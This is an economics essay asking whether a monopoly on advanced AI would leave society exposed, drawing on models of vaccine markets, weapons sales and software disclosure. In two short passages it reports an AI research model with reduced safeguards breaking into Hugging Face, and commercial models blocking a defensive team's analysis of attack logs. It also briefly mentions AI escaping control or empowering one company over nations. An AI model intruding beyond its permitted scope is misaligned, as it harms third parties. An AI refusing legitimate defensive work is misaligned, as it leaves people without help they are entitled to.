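# Would a monopoly on advanced AI leave society vulnerable?

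## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Few others can afford to join them, because training a new system costs billions of dollars, according to Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. One of these companies may therefore temporarily have an ability that nobody else has. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, Anthropic did not put the model on general sale and gave access to twelve partner organisations and over forty others that maintain critical software.

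A monopoly holder is a firm that alone controls a capability for which others have no adequate substitute, meaning no other model or tool that does the specific job well enough. The firm is a monopoly holder only for that job and only until others have an adequate substitute. For example, a company can be one of many that sell chatbots and still be the only one with a model that finds software flaws well enough.

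Some critics argue that a monopoly holder out for profit will leave everyone else more exposed to attack, accident or coercion than they need be, even without malice or blunder, because it profits from their exposure. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, likened the marketing of Mythos to building a bomb and then announcing, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", as Neowin reported in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. This is a competitor's jibe, but it contains the economic idea that whoever sells the shelter gains from the fear of bombs. Konwinski makes a more political complaint, that a few private firms decide who may work at the frontier and that errors survive because too few outsiders can look for them.

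Cotra (2026) makes the strongest claim, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability. The rest of society might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", Anthropic's family of models.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. One firm controls the capability, and others have no adequate substitute.
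2. The firm sets its prices, customers, releases and safety spending so as to maximise profit.
3. Its profit rises with some form of public exposure, or at least does not fall enough to deter it.
4. People outside the firm cannot protect themselves without the capability.
5. So society ends up more vulnerable than it need be.

Profit maximisation is a modelling assumption, and a firm's conduct rarely shows whether it is true, because a cautious firm and a greedy one may act the same way. Either could have restricted the release of Mythos, as Anthropic did. Anthropic presented the restriction as a head start for defenders before others caught up, within six to eighteen months, while Altman presented it as salesmanship.

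The argument depends mostly on the premise about profit and exposure, which has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the firm profits from danger to the public because frightened people pay more. On the weak reading, the firm gains nothing from the danger but bears too little of the damage to bother preventing it. The weak reading is much easier to defend, but it is also true of many firms that have many competitors, so by itself it gives little reason to object to monopoly in particular.

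The premise about self-protection can fail even when one firm is well ahead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The response team had to work through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards treated the real attack code in the logs as offensive and blocked the requests. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model running on its own machines. Reading the attack logs did not require the best model in the world.

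### Games, harms and prices

Economists usually study claims of this kind as games, which are situations where each decision-maker's result depends partly on what the others choose. *GT-HarmBench*, a benchmark built from strategic dilemmas in AI safety, describes two invented companies, OrionAI and NovaMind, that each decide whether to enforce strict safeguards against misuse or quietly loosen them. If both are strict, each loses some lucrative but risky customers but still does reasonably well. OrionAI does best if it alone loosens, because it picks up those customers while NovaMind's strictness still blocks many criminals. It does worst if it alone stays strict, because it bears the costs and loses the business.

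OrionAI's best strategy is the choice that gives it the best result given what NovaMind does. In this case, OrionAI does better by loosening whether or not NovaMind does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives NovaMind the same choice, so NovaMind can reason the same way, and both companies loosen. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone else, and this one gives criminals more opportunities than they would have if both companies were strict.

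A monopoly holder does not lose customers to a laxer rival, but its best choices still depend on what its buyers, attackers and governments do.

The Hugging Face break-in also illustrates an externality, a cost or benefit of some activity that falls on people who are not party to it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to an internal research model taking part in security tests with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had no part in those tests and got the damage anyway, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites the attack as a case of one firm's AI agents imposing costs on another. A firm internalises such harm to the extent that it ends up paying for it, through lawsuits, say, or lost customers. Commey writes the private objective of an AI laboratory as

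U = π − χJ

where π is profit, J is the expected harm over time, with later harm counted for less, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory internalises. Suppose a decision adds $10 million to profit and $100 million to harm. A firm with χ at 0.05 counts the harm as $5 million and goes ahead. It would stop only if χ rose above 0.1. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general case that AI firms take large private gains while failing to internalise the full social costs, and it counts catastrophic risks among the externalities.

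Judging whether society is "more vulnerable than it need be" requires a standard. The usual one is the social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. Commey's planner adds up the benefits to all users, then subtracts the full harm and any loss that nobody can undo. The firm's objective leaves out harm the firm does not bear and benefits it cannot charge for. Making the firm liable for every dollar of damage would correct only the first omission.

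The two gaps can lead a profit-seeking firm either to deploy too much AI or to restrict access to it too tightly. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much capable AI to deploy when deployment raises the losses from a security breach. Outsiders lose e dollars for every dollar the firm loses. A planner who counts the total damage, which is (1 + e) times the firm's own loss, never deploys more than the firm does. In *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), the externality is a benefit to third parties, and the provider chooses how tightly to restrict access. Restriction raises prices and cuts off those benefits, and the provider restricts more than the planner would.

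Willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for a good, is where the strong reading of the profit premise gets its force. For a protective good it depends on how exposed the buyer is without it. Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases*, give the exact form for a vaccine: a buyer will pay up to θHΦ, where θ is the chance that the vaccine works, H is the harm from an infection, and Φ is the chance that an unprotected person catches the disease. In their model

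Φ = 1 − 1 / ((1 − v)R₀)

until the disease dies out, after which Φ is zero. Here v is the share of people already immune through vaccination, and R₀ is the number of people one sick person would infect if nobody were immune. Take R₀ = 4, an infection that costs its victim $1,000, and a vaccine that almost always works. With nobody vaccinated, a buyer would pay about $750. With half the population immune the figure is about $500, and at three quarters it reaches zero, because the disease has gone. Every successful sale lowers what the next customer will pay.

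A seller can sometimes extract money from people who never buy. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) was written with post-Soviet Ukraine in mind, which the United States and Russia paid to give up missiles that neither of them wanted. Suppose a state has no use for a missile but would lose $500 million if its neighbour got one. It would pay up to $500 million to block that sale, provided it believes the sale would otherwise go ahead. The seller therefore needs commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to a threat, price or promise, because an empty threat earns nothing. The state cannot protect itself by refusing to deal, since the paper assumes, realistically, that buyers cannot "escape to the moon" to avoid the effects of a sale to someone else.

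### Worse than a planner, worse than rivals, worse than open release

People who argue about AI monopolies often conflate three comparisons: the monopoly holder with the social planner, with several competing firms, and with open release. In open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, so anyone can download, run and modify the model and nobody can recall it.

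A monopoly on advanced AI could leave society more vulnerable than a planner would, but less vulnerable than competition or open release would. The natural measure is residual harm, the expected damage that remains after everyone has made their choices about protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 20 under a planner, 40 under a monopoly, 60 with several firms racing each other and 70 after open release. The claim about monopoly would then be true, but breaking up the monopoly would increase the harm. No such planner exists, so showing that a monopoly does worse than one is little help in deciding what to do.

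Competition can be better or worse than monopoly. For vaccines, Goodkin-Gold and colleagues find that the market does much worse under monopoly than under perfect competition. For dangerous technology, competition is often worse. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race to human-level AI as a contest in which rivals speed up despite acknowledging a risk of catastrophe. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* includes markets where rivals' adoption may push firms to use a frontier system that a firm on its own would have rejected. Cotra worries about a dominant company but concedes that a tighter race leaves less slack for making AI safe.

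These results are compatible because the effect of a monopoly depends on what it sells. A monopolist typically raises the price and sells less, which is harmful if the product protects people but may be the monopoly's main benefit if the product also creates danger. A model that finds software flaws does both, which is a large part of why textbook economics can't easily settle the dispute.

The comparison with open release is different because a monopoly holder can keep controls over its model that publication gives up. Under controlled access, users reach the model only through its developer, who can choose them, monitor them and cut them off. Open weights remove the developer's access fees, but also its oversight. Commey compares controlled access with two forms of open release and with a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the capability before everyone else, and finds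 that each of the four is best under some assumptions. He also argues that the firm's own preference is a poor guide, because a firm may restrict too much to protect subscription revenue and customers' dependence, or publish too much to undercut a competitor while others bear the harm from misuse.

### Attackers, accidents and the holder itself

Society can also be vulnerable in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, which covers outside attackers; malfunctions, which cover accidents, including AI that escapes human control; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. None of these categories covers the developer itself as a threat. Cotra describes that danger, in which police and armed forces depend wholly on one company, or a company keeps its best AI to itself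 and uses it to design weapons.

The incentives differ in each case. Outside attackers create customers for whoever sells protection, so profit can rise with exposure. Accidents fit only the weak reading of the profit premise, that the firm bears too small a share of the damage to take enough care. OpenAI, for example, had nothing obvious to gain from its model breaking into Hugging Face. Where the holder itself is the danger, society's exposure gives it bargaining power. People would also find it hardest to protect themselves in this case, because the only adequate defence would come from the firm that threatens them.

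A measure that helps with one danger can worsen another. For example, controlled access keeps a hacking tool away from some criminals but makes every legitimate user depend on the company that runs the tool.

### Models borrowed from vaccines, weapons and software

Monopolies over an AI capability are new and so far rare, so most of the formal models come from older markets in which a sale helps or harms people outside it. Economists have studied these markets for decades. Vaccines are the standard case of a firm selling protection. In weapons sales, one buyer's purchase endangers others. Work on software security covers secret knowledge of a weakness and the timing of its release. The results from each market apply to AI only if the assumptions behind them also hold for AI.

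In the vaccine models, people will pay less for a vaccine as more of the population is protected, because protected people stop passing on the disease. AI protection works the same way only if defending one organisation lowers the danger to others. Fixing shared software plausibly does this, at least for everyone who installs the fix. A private monitoring service might instead divert attackers to unprotected organisations. Those organisations would then pay more as protection spread, giving the seller a strong incentive to cover everyone. Even for vaccines, the result does not always hold. *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) shows that selling to every susceptible person can be profitable during an outbreak, because people infected before the vaccine arrived remain a threat to anyone unvaccinated. Computer criminals seem to pose a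 similar threat if they keep attacking no matter how many targets are protected. AI companies also differ from vaccine makers in that their own models may be part of the threat.

The weapons model has a single indivisible object, one eventual owner and a seller whose threats everyone believes. An AI company, by contrast, can sell the same capability to thousands of customers at once and withdraw it later. It would also struggle to convince anyone that it would sell to criminals unless paid not to. The model applies best to AI in its treatment of outsiders, who suffer from a sale whether or not they bid.

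The closest related work is in software security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the custom of giving a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. The custom works if attackers do not already know of the flaw, if the repair comes before someone else finds the flaw independently, and if attackers need time to work out an attack from the repair. AI is weakening all three conditions. Working out an attack from a repair, for example, used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. Landolt and colleagues therefore analyse the AI laboratory's decision about when to release its model. The laboratory commits to a release schedule, and defenders and attackers then respond. In their analysis, the laboratory does best by giving defenders the model first. But they assume that the laboratory's payoff includes the defenders' welfare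 as well as the cost of delaying the release. A laboratory that cared only about that cost would release to both sides at once.

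## Selling protection while the threat remains

A firm that sells protection is the clearest candidate for the strong reading of the claim, that a monopoly holder profits from public danger. Suppose one company sells the vaccine for the earlier example disease, which has R₀ = 4 and costs each victim $1,000, and can make doses for almost nothing. If it wants 40% of people to buy, it can charge about $583, which brings in $233 per person in the population. To reach half the population, it must cut the price to $500, which brings in $250. At 60%, the price falls to $375 and revenue to $225. At 75%, the disease dies out and nobody will pay anything. The company earns the most by protecting half the population and leaving the disease in circulation.

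Goodkin-Gold and colleagues use the same R₀ as a round number for HIV. In their model, a quarter of the population ends up infected under the monopolist, compared with three quarters without a vaccine. The monopolist captures a quarter of the vaccine's potential benefit and consumers get half. The remaining quarter is lost to infections that a lower price would have prevented.

### Why eradication does not pay

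A firm that needs paying customers needs some disease, because nobody will pay for protection once the risk has gone.

*Disease Eradication* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1995 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1997) made the case formally. Its main result, as summarised in *Which Diseases Generate the Largest Epidemiological Externalities?* (Kremer, Snyder and Williams, 2008), is that a seller with market power leaves some disease in circulation even in the long run, once the infection rate has stopped changing.

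Competition doesn't eradicate the disease either. In *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, Philipson (1999) explains that as the disease recedes, fewer people get vaccinated, so the number who can catch it grows and the disease comes back. This happens at any positive price, and even competing firms must charge enough to cover their costs. Philipson concludes that the general difficulty comes from the buyers' side of the market, because the people who would gain most from eradication belong to future generations and cannot pay today's producers for it.

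The monopolist has a further motive to stop short of eradicating the disease, because eradication would end demand for its product. A competing firm is too small to consider how its own sales affect the disease. The case against monopoly therefore depends on how far short of eradication the monopolist stops. In the HIV example, competing firms with a nearly costless vaccine would get very close to eradication, while the monopolist would leave a quarter of the population infected.

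Mechoulan (2007), in *Market structure and communicable diseases*, reached a similar conclusion for treatments given to people who are already ill. In some of his numerical simulations, the monopolist's price and the level of disease stabilise with the disease still present. A planner typically eradicates the disease or, where that is impossible, subsidises treatment for as long as the disease can be controlled. The simulations are not a general proof, and Mechoulan adds a complication that favours the monopolist, which is that heavy use of a drug breeds resistant strains. Resistance widens the gap between the monopolist's outcome and the planner's, but a mixture of monopoly and competition may still do better than competition alone, because a high price discourages overuse.

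Real markets provide some support for the buyers' side of this theory. Philipson points out that of roughly forty vaccines on the market, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its disease. He also cites a study that followed men in San Francisco from 1983 to 1992. As the share with HIV rose, the rate at which uninfected men caught it fell, as one would expect if people take more care when danger grows. He concedes that the same pattern could appear if the men at highest risk caught it first. Evidence that monopolists deliberately hold back is harder to find because governments rarely leave vaccine markets alone, and Goodkin-Gold and colleagues call the unregulated market they analyze "somewhat counterfactual".

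### The same problem in round numbers

A simpler example lets us compare monopoly, competition and the planner directly. Suppose an AI service protects computer users against attacks that spread between unprotected machines. A share x of users has the service, which works perfectly and costs $10 per user to provide. An unprotected user's expected loss is 100(1 − x) dollars, which is $100 when nobody has protection and almost nothing when nearly everyone does.

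That expected loss is also the most a user will pay. To sell to a share x of users, the monopolist must set its price at 100(1 − x), and its profit per head of the whole user population is

x[100(1 − x) − 10] = 90x − 100x²

Profit is greatest at x = 0.45, where the price is $55 and the profit is $20.25. Residual harm is the share of unprotected users multiplied by the loss each expects, or 100(1 − x)², which is $30.25 at this level of coverage. Competing firms would push the price down to the $10 cost, and users would keep buying until the expected loss of those still unprotected fell to $10, at 90% coverage. A planner minimising the sum of residual harm and the cost of protection, 100(1 − x)² + 10x, would choose 95% coverage.

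| | Coverage | Price | Residual harm | Cost of protection | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection on sale | 0% | – | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Monopoly | 45% | $55 | $30.25 | $4.50 | $34.75 |
| Competition | 90% | $10 | $1 | $9 | $10 |
| Planner | 95% | – | $0.25 | $9.50 | $9.75 |

All the dollar figures except the price are averages over every user, protected or not.

Competing firms protect nearly as many users as a planner would, while a monopolist protects far fewer. At 45% coverage, protecting one more user saves that user $55 and saves the remaining unprotected users a combined $55. A planner counts both gains. A competing firm counts only the first, because that is all it can charge for. The monopolist also counts only the first, but subtracts $45 from it, because users who are safer will pay less for protection and it must cut its price to all its existing customers. That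 leaves $10, which only just covers the cost of protecting another user, so the monopolist stops at 45%.

This differs from the usual complaint about monopoly prices. If users were identical and their risks independent, a monopolist could charge each of them the full value of protection and still serve them all, leaving them poorer but no less safe. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues note that the spread of the disease gives the monopolist in their model a reason to leave identical buyers unprotected.

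The example also supports the strong reading. If the loss with nobody protected were $200 instead of $100, the monopolist's profit would rise from $20.25 to about $45. In Goodkin-Gold and colleagues' model of an epidemic, the monopolist's profit likewise never falls as the disease becomes more infectious. But these models take the danger as given, so they show that a seller can gain from a threat, but not that it would create one.

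The monopolist's product still cuts the total loss by about two thirds compared with having no product. Competing firms in the example make no profit, so none could recover the cost of inventing the product. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues raise the same issue about forcing vaccine makers to share their technology, where any gain from competition must be weighed against the effect on innovation.

### When a monopolist protects everyone

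The result weakens if part of the threat remains however many people buy, as it does in an epidemic when some people are already infected. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues show that for a perfectly effective vaccine, a monopolist will sell to every susceptible person if and only if

(1 − e^(−R₀I))(1 − R₀S e^(−R₀I)) > c

where I is the share of people infected when the vaccine arrives, S is the share who can still catch the disease, and c is the cost of a dose divided by the harm it can prevent. The left side approaches 1 as R₀ grows, so the condition holds for any sufficiently infectious disease.

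The disease may have to be extremely infectious to meet this condition, though. In October 2020, about 0.19% of people in Britain had Covid and 93.6% could still catch it. With those shares and a free vaccine, a disease would meet the condition only if its R₀ were in the thousands, far higher than that of Covid or measles. If 30% of people were already infected and the rest were susceptible, a disease with any R₀ would meet it, again assuming a free vaccine. The result therefore matters most where the existing threat is large.

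A monopolist can more easily sell a vaccine to everyone if the vaccine is imperfect, because some vaccinated people can still spread the disease. Even so, in Goodkin-Gold and colleagues' model, with Covid's original R₀ of 2.8 and a vaccine that works 80% of the time, the monopolist charges a price equal to 49% of the harm from infection, and only 51% of susceptible people buy. Greater danger can lead people to buy protection when they would otherwise have relied on others to buy it. With the more infectious Delta variant, the price rises by 28%, but coverage also rises, to 74%, and society ends up 6% better off than with the original strain.

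To add a lasting threat to the computer example, suppose that besides facing attacks that spread between machines, each unprotected user expects to lose k dollars to criminals who attack directly, whatever other users do. The monopolist then covers a share (90 + k)/200 of users. At k = 110, it covers everyone and charges $110, eleven times what the service costs to provide. So a monopoly can be very expensive without making society more vulnerable, if most of the danger doesn't depend on how many others are protected.

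The other way to reach full protection is for a government to buy it for everyone. If the company offers the government a single take-it-or-leave-it contract, the most it can charge is the loss that protection prevents. Users lose an average of $100 each without protection and $0.25 with 95% coverage, so the government would pay up to $99.75 per person. Providing the service costs $9.50 per person, which leaves the company a profit of up to $90.25, more than four times what it makes from individual sales. No other level of coverage would earn it more. The company still maximizes profit, but it now chooses the same coverage as the planner would, because the buyer pays for the safety of third parties as well as its own.

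The failure in the example therefore comes from selling to users individually. A monopolist could in theory offer users the same deal, with nobody protected unless nearly all of them pay. But each user would prefer to let the others sign up, and the company would be tempted to return to individual sales if the scheme collapsed, so it needs a buyer who can act for the whole group.

### What subsidies and bulk purchase cost

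Governments can also leave individual sales in place and subsidise them. This is cheap when firms compete. In the computer example, the price has to fall from $10 to $5 to raise coverage from 90% to 95%, so a subsidy of $5 per protected user is enough.

A monopolist keeps half of every dollar of subsidy and passes on the other half as a lower price. To cut the price from $55 to $5, the government would have to pay the company $100 per protected user, ten times the cost of the service. The company's profit would be $90.25 per head, the same as it would get from the best possible public contract. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues find that vaccines would need subsidies on a similar scale. The subsidy for each course would have to be at least three times the lifetime harm of an infection for HIV, and fifteen times for measles. They consider subsidies this large impractical.

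Philipson argues that subsidies also disappoint because raising vaccination reduces the disease, which makes people outside the scheme less willing to vaccinate. A late subsidy is also poor value, because fear of the disease has already persuaded many people to protect themselves, and the government pays for what they would have done anyway. *Policy Trap and Optimal Subsidization Policy under Limited Supply of Vaccines* gives numerical examples in which a uniform subsidy increases the disease, because scarce doses go to people with few contacts instead of those most likely to spread it. A government paying for AI-based defence while computing power is scarce could make a similar mistake if it subsidised every organisation equally and left the most connected networks waiting.

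Bulk purchase can achieve the same coverage for much less, depending on how the two sides bargain. The $99.75 contract assumes that the company will sell to nobody if the government refuses, but that threat is hard to believe when the company could earn $20.25 per head from individual sales. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the company will sell on the private market if talks fail. In the computer example, users would then bear $55 per head in payments and losses combined. The government should therefore accept any price up to $54.75, since the remaining $0.25 of harm would leave users no worse off, and the company should accept anything above $29.75. If they split the difference, the government pays $42.25, less than half the cost of the subsidy for the same 95% coverage.

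That is still more than four times what the service costs to provide, so a public buyer doesn't remove the monopolist's power. It doesn't guarantee enough supply either. *Designing intervention scheme for vaccine market* describes an earlier model by Chick and colleagues in which a single manufacturer sells flu vaccine to a government. The manufacturer makes too little because it bears all the risk that production goes wrong. A contract in which the government shares the cost gives the manufacturer a reason to make the right amount.

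Whether a firm will accept money to end a threat also depends on how long it expects to keep earning from that threat. Philipson compares the profit from a subsidised campaign that ends in eradication with the profit from selling indefinitely at a higher price. Suppose a company could make $60 million from a one-year campaign, or $20 million a year while the threat lasts. It should accept the campaign only if it expects its monopoly to last less than three more years. Vaccine monopolies can last longer than that. According to Kremer and colleagues, several vaccines developed in the 1980s had no second producer in the United States for more than eight years. An AI company that expects rivals to catch up within six to eighteen months has much less future income to lose by ending the threat.

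### How far AI-based defence behaves like a vaccine

Economists and engineers applied these ideas to computer security well before AI could find software flaws. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) notes that when one user installs anti-malware software, others become safer and get less value from installing it themselves. *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* (2010) makes the same point about security updates, which also protect people who do not install them. In *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), better security technology can even reduce the number of users who adopt it. The vaccine comparison is therefore fair for threats that spread between machines.

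Safer neighbours may not always reduce demand. *Security Pricing as Enabler of Cyber-Insurance* (Pal, Golubchik and colleagues, 2016) models a monopoly vendor whose customers get more from each unit of protection when their connections are better protected. For instance, a company gains little from securing its own systems if attackers can get in through a careless supplier. Under this assumption, every sale makes other customers willing to pay more, so the vendor has a reason to spread protection instead of rationing it. In the paper's simulations, a monopolist can raise its profit margin by up to about 25% by setting different prices based on customers' positions in the network and their spending on security. If safer neighbours instead reduce demand, the seller has the opposite incentive. Which assumption fits AI-based defence probably varies from threat to threat.

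Unlike a vaccine, a software patch can protect everyone who uses the software at once. An AI company can tell the organisation that maintains the software about a flaw, or give it access to the model, instead of selling protection to millions of people one at a time. The maintainer can then send the patch to every user for almost nothing. Anthropic's decision to supply Mythos to organisations that maintain critical software looks more like a bulk contract than like the monopolist in the example. But a patch protects only those who install it. The maintainer may also have little money, particularly if it gives its software away, and may be willing to pay far less than the patch is worth to all its users. A public buyer could make up the difference without opening the model to everyone, including attackers.

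The company may prefer to sell a product that relieves the harm without removing the threat. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues compare a vaccine with a drug that relieves symptoms but doesn't stop the disease from spreading. If both work equally often and cost nothing to make, a monopolist always earns more from the drug when the disease would persist, because treating one patient doesn't reduce the next one's need. The drug's equivalent in computer security would be a service that cleans up after break-ins rather than a repair that prevents them. The monopolist's preference for the drug doesn't always harm society, since it would ration the vaccine but sell the drug to every patient. For products that work 80% of the time, society does better with the monopolist's vaccine only if R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, is above 16, about the level of measles. Still,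 an AI company that used its best model for monitoring subscriptions and delayed permanent repairs would be acting much as this analysis predicts.

Attackers also adapt as viruses do, but deliberately, looking for another route once defenders close one. Because they adapt and new software brings new flaws, complete eradication is unlikely, and the monopolist has much less reason to fear it. A company that repairs every flaw it finds this year will probably still have customers next year, so it loses less future business by doing the job well. Mechoulan's warning about drug resistance may apply here too, because attackers have a strong reason to learn how to defeat a defence that everyone uses.

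Finally, the vaccine seller in these models has one product and no reputation to protect. An AI company sells many services to the same customers, and it could lose their business if they discovered that it had left them exposed to keep prices up. If the monopolist in the computer example lost 50 cents of other business for every dollar of residual harm, it would raise coverage from 45% to about 63%. If it lost a full dollar, coverage would still reach only 72.5%, because each extra sale would still lower the price it could charge everyone else. Concern for its reputation would also push the company to expand coverage only if customers could tell that it was able to protect more people, which is hard to judge when no one else has a comparable model.

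## Selling a dangerous capability, or being paid not to

Unlike the vaccine seller, which profits from a danger it doesn't create, a company that sells a dangerous capability creates some of the danger with each sale. Suppose the monopoly holder has a tool for breaking into computer networks. As with Ukraine's missiles, people who have no use for the tool may pay to keep it from others. Jehiel and colleagues worked out the most that such a seller can earn. In the simplest version of their model, a seller that takes as much money as it can from its customers also keeps the tool from dangerous buyers.

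### Charging buyers for their worst fears

Suppose two rival states, A and B, are the only possible buyers of a single copy of the tool. State A would gain $4 million from the tool and cause B $10 million of damage. State B would gain $5 million and cause A $8 million of damage. Selling to either state would do more harm than good, and the tool harms nobody while the seller keeps it.

The seller announces rules, and each state then decides whether to take part without knowing the other's decision. The seller cannot charge a state that stays out. If both take part, the seller keeps the tool and charges A $8 million and B $10 million. If only one takes part, that state gets the tool and pays what the tool is worth to it. If neither takes part, the seller keeps the tool and collects nothing.

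| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A takes part | A loses 8, B loses 10, seller gets 18 | A breaks even, B loses 10, seller gets 4 |
| A stays out | A loses 8, B breaks even, seller gets 5 | Nobody gains or loses |

Each state's result depends only on what the other does. Whatever A chooses, it loses $8 million if B takes part and nothing if B stays out. A discount of one dollar is therefore enough to make taking part the better choice for both. The seller collects $18 million and keeps the tool, although both states would be better off if neither took part.

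Now there is a third state, C, which would gain $6 million from the tool and do only $1 million of damage to each of the others. C would lose $2 million if A got the tool and $3 million if B did. A sale to C has a net benefit of $4 million, so the seller sells to C. It charges C $9 million, which is the $6 million the tool is worth to C plus the $3 million C would lose if B got it instead. A pays $7 million and B pays $9 million, for a total of $25 million.

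A has now lost $7 million in payments and $1 million in damage, as much as if B had bought the tool. B has lost $10 million, as much as if A had bought it. Even C, which got the tool, is $3 million worse off than if the tool had never existed.

The general formula for the seller's revenue, ignoring the small discounts, is

R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + max(0, S)

where wᵢ is the most that buyer i could lose from someone else's purchase, and S is the best net result of any sale, counting the buyer's gain minus the damage to everyone else. With three states, the worst losses add up to $21 million and S is $4 million. No scheme can earn more, because a buyer can always stay out and lose at most wᵢ, so it will never accept a deal that leaves it worse off than that. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes the result as the seller taking the buyers' worst fears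 on top of the whole social surplus.

### An efficient outcome that everyone pays for

This monopolist meets the planner's standard because it sells the tool when a sale does more good than harm and otherwise keeps it. The payments are large, but they only move money from the buyers to the seller. The seller acts this way because it charges everyone a sale would affect, which gives it a stake in their losses. In the two-state case, it could sell the tool to B for $15 million, but it earns $3 million more by keeping it, because A would pay nothing once there was no sale left to prevent.

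The strong reading of the claim still holds, because the seller profits from danger. If the tool were twice as destructive, the seller's income in the two-state case would double to $36 million. In the model, the tool already exists, but a company also decides what to build. It could spend $17 million developing a tool whose only use is to frighten A and B, and still make a $1 million profit. A planner would count the whole $17 million as waste.

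In 1994 Ukraine, which had inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, received $350 million in economic aid from the United States, another $350 million for dismantling nuclear weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton. Jehiel and colleagues also cite an assumption that Russia cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. In a second case, China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries, and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

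In both cases, governments gave a seller something valuable for not selling. The cases are weaker evidence that a seller can set a price that reflects the buyers' worst fears. Some of the money Ukraine received paid for the dismantling itself, and Ukraine had good reason to disarm anyway, since a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year by one estimate. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was surely worth more to the United States than the $900 million it offered that year.

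### When the seller cannot tell which buyers are dangerous

So far the seller has known exactly how much damage each buyer would do, but a real seller usually doesn't know, and asking the buyers won't help. The damage falls on other people, so it doesn't affect what a buyer will pay, and if harmless buyers got better treatment, every buyer would claim to be harmless. Jehiel and colleagues prove that a seller who relies on buyers' reports cannot treat them differently based on the damage they say they would do. If damage is unrelated to how much buyers value the tool, the seller can respond only to the average damage.

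Suppose there are two buyers, each of whom would gain somewhere between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. Nine times out of ten a buyer would do no damage, and the tenth time it would do $3 million of damage to the other buyer. The average damage is $0.3 million. The seller does best by selling to the buyer with more to gain, as long as

2v − 1 ≥ 0.3

where v is that buyer's gain in millions. The left side is the gain minus an allowance of 1 − v, which the seller must make because buyers will understate their gains if that gets them a lower price. The seller therefore sells to anyone who would gain at least $0.65 million and more than the other buyer. A buyer who gains $0.9 million and does $3 million of damage can get the tool, at a net cost to society of $2.1 million. A harmless buyer who would gain $0.6 million cannot.

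The monopolist in this model can sell too much as well as too little, while monopolists are usually criticized only for selling too little. But it becomes more cautious as the average danger rises. In an example from Jehiel and colleagues, converted to the same units, the damage is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. A buyer must then gain at least $0.75 million to get the tool, compared with $0.5 million if the tool were harmless. The seller makes fewer sales, but its expected income rises from about $0.42 million to $1.11 million, because even a buyer with no chance of getting the tool pays $0.375 million.

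The proof also requires that a buyer's chance of getting the tool never fall as the buyer's gain from it rises, and this condition matters more for AI. If the buyers with the most to gain are also the most dangerous, the seller cannot use price to turn them away and still serve safer buyers who would pay less. To exclude only the dangerous buyers, it has to find out who its customers are and what they are doing, which is easier under controlled access.

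### Threats that nobody believes

The seller collects its money by threatening anyone who refuses with the worst possible outcome, even when carrying out the threat would earn it less than another sale. In the three-state case, it must threaten to give the tool to A if B refuses to take part. But C would outbid A, and B would lose only $1 million with C as the owner. If B expects the seller to take the best offer, it has little reason to pay the $9 million.

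A seller without believable threats collects less and may also do more harm. Suppose a spyware company would gain $10 million from the tool, and two phone manufacturers would each lose $8 million if the company got it. A sale would cost society $6 million overall. A seller with believable threats would keep the tool and collect $8 million from each manufacturer, or $16 million in total. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, neither manufacturer would bid more than the $8 million it stands to lose, so the spyware company would win the tool for about $8 million.

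If the spyware company would gain only $3 million, either manufacturer could outbid it and lock the tool away, but each would prefer that the other do so. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that in a situation like this at least one of the firms will stay out of the auction. It suggests that such defensive buying could explain why some patents end up with firms that never use them.

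Jehiel and colleagues likewise expect a seller that cannot make binding commitments to end up further from the social optimum. Few customers would believe an AI company's threats to arm their enemies, so the reassuring result about efficiency is hard to apply to such a company.

A promise not to sell also has to be believable, or nobody will pay for it. Ukraine could make its promise believable by destroying its missiles. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) finds that a seller maximising its revenue may destroy an unsold item, or threaten to destroy it if a buyer refuses to take part. An AI company could delete a model, but it would still know how to train another, so those paying it not to sell might have to keep paying.

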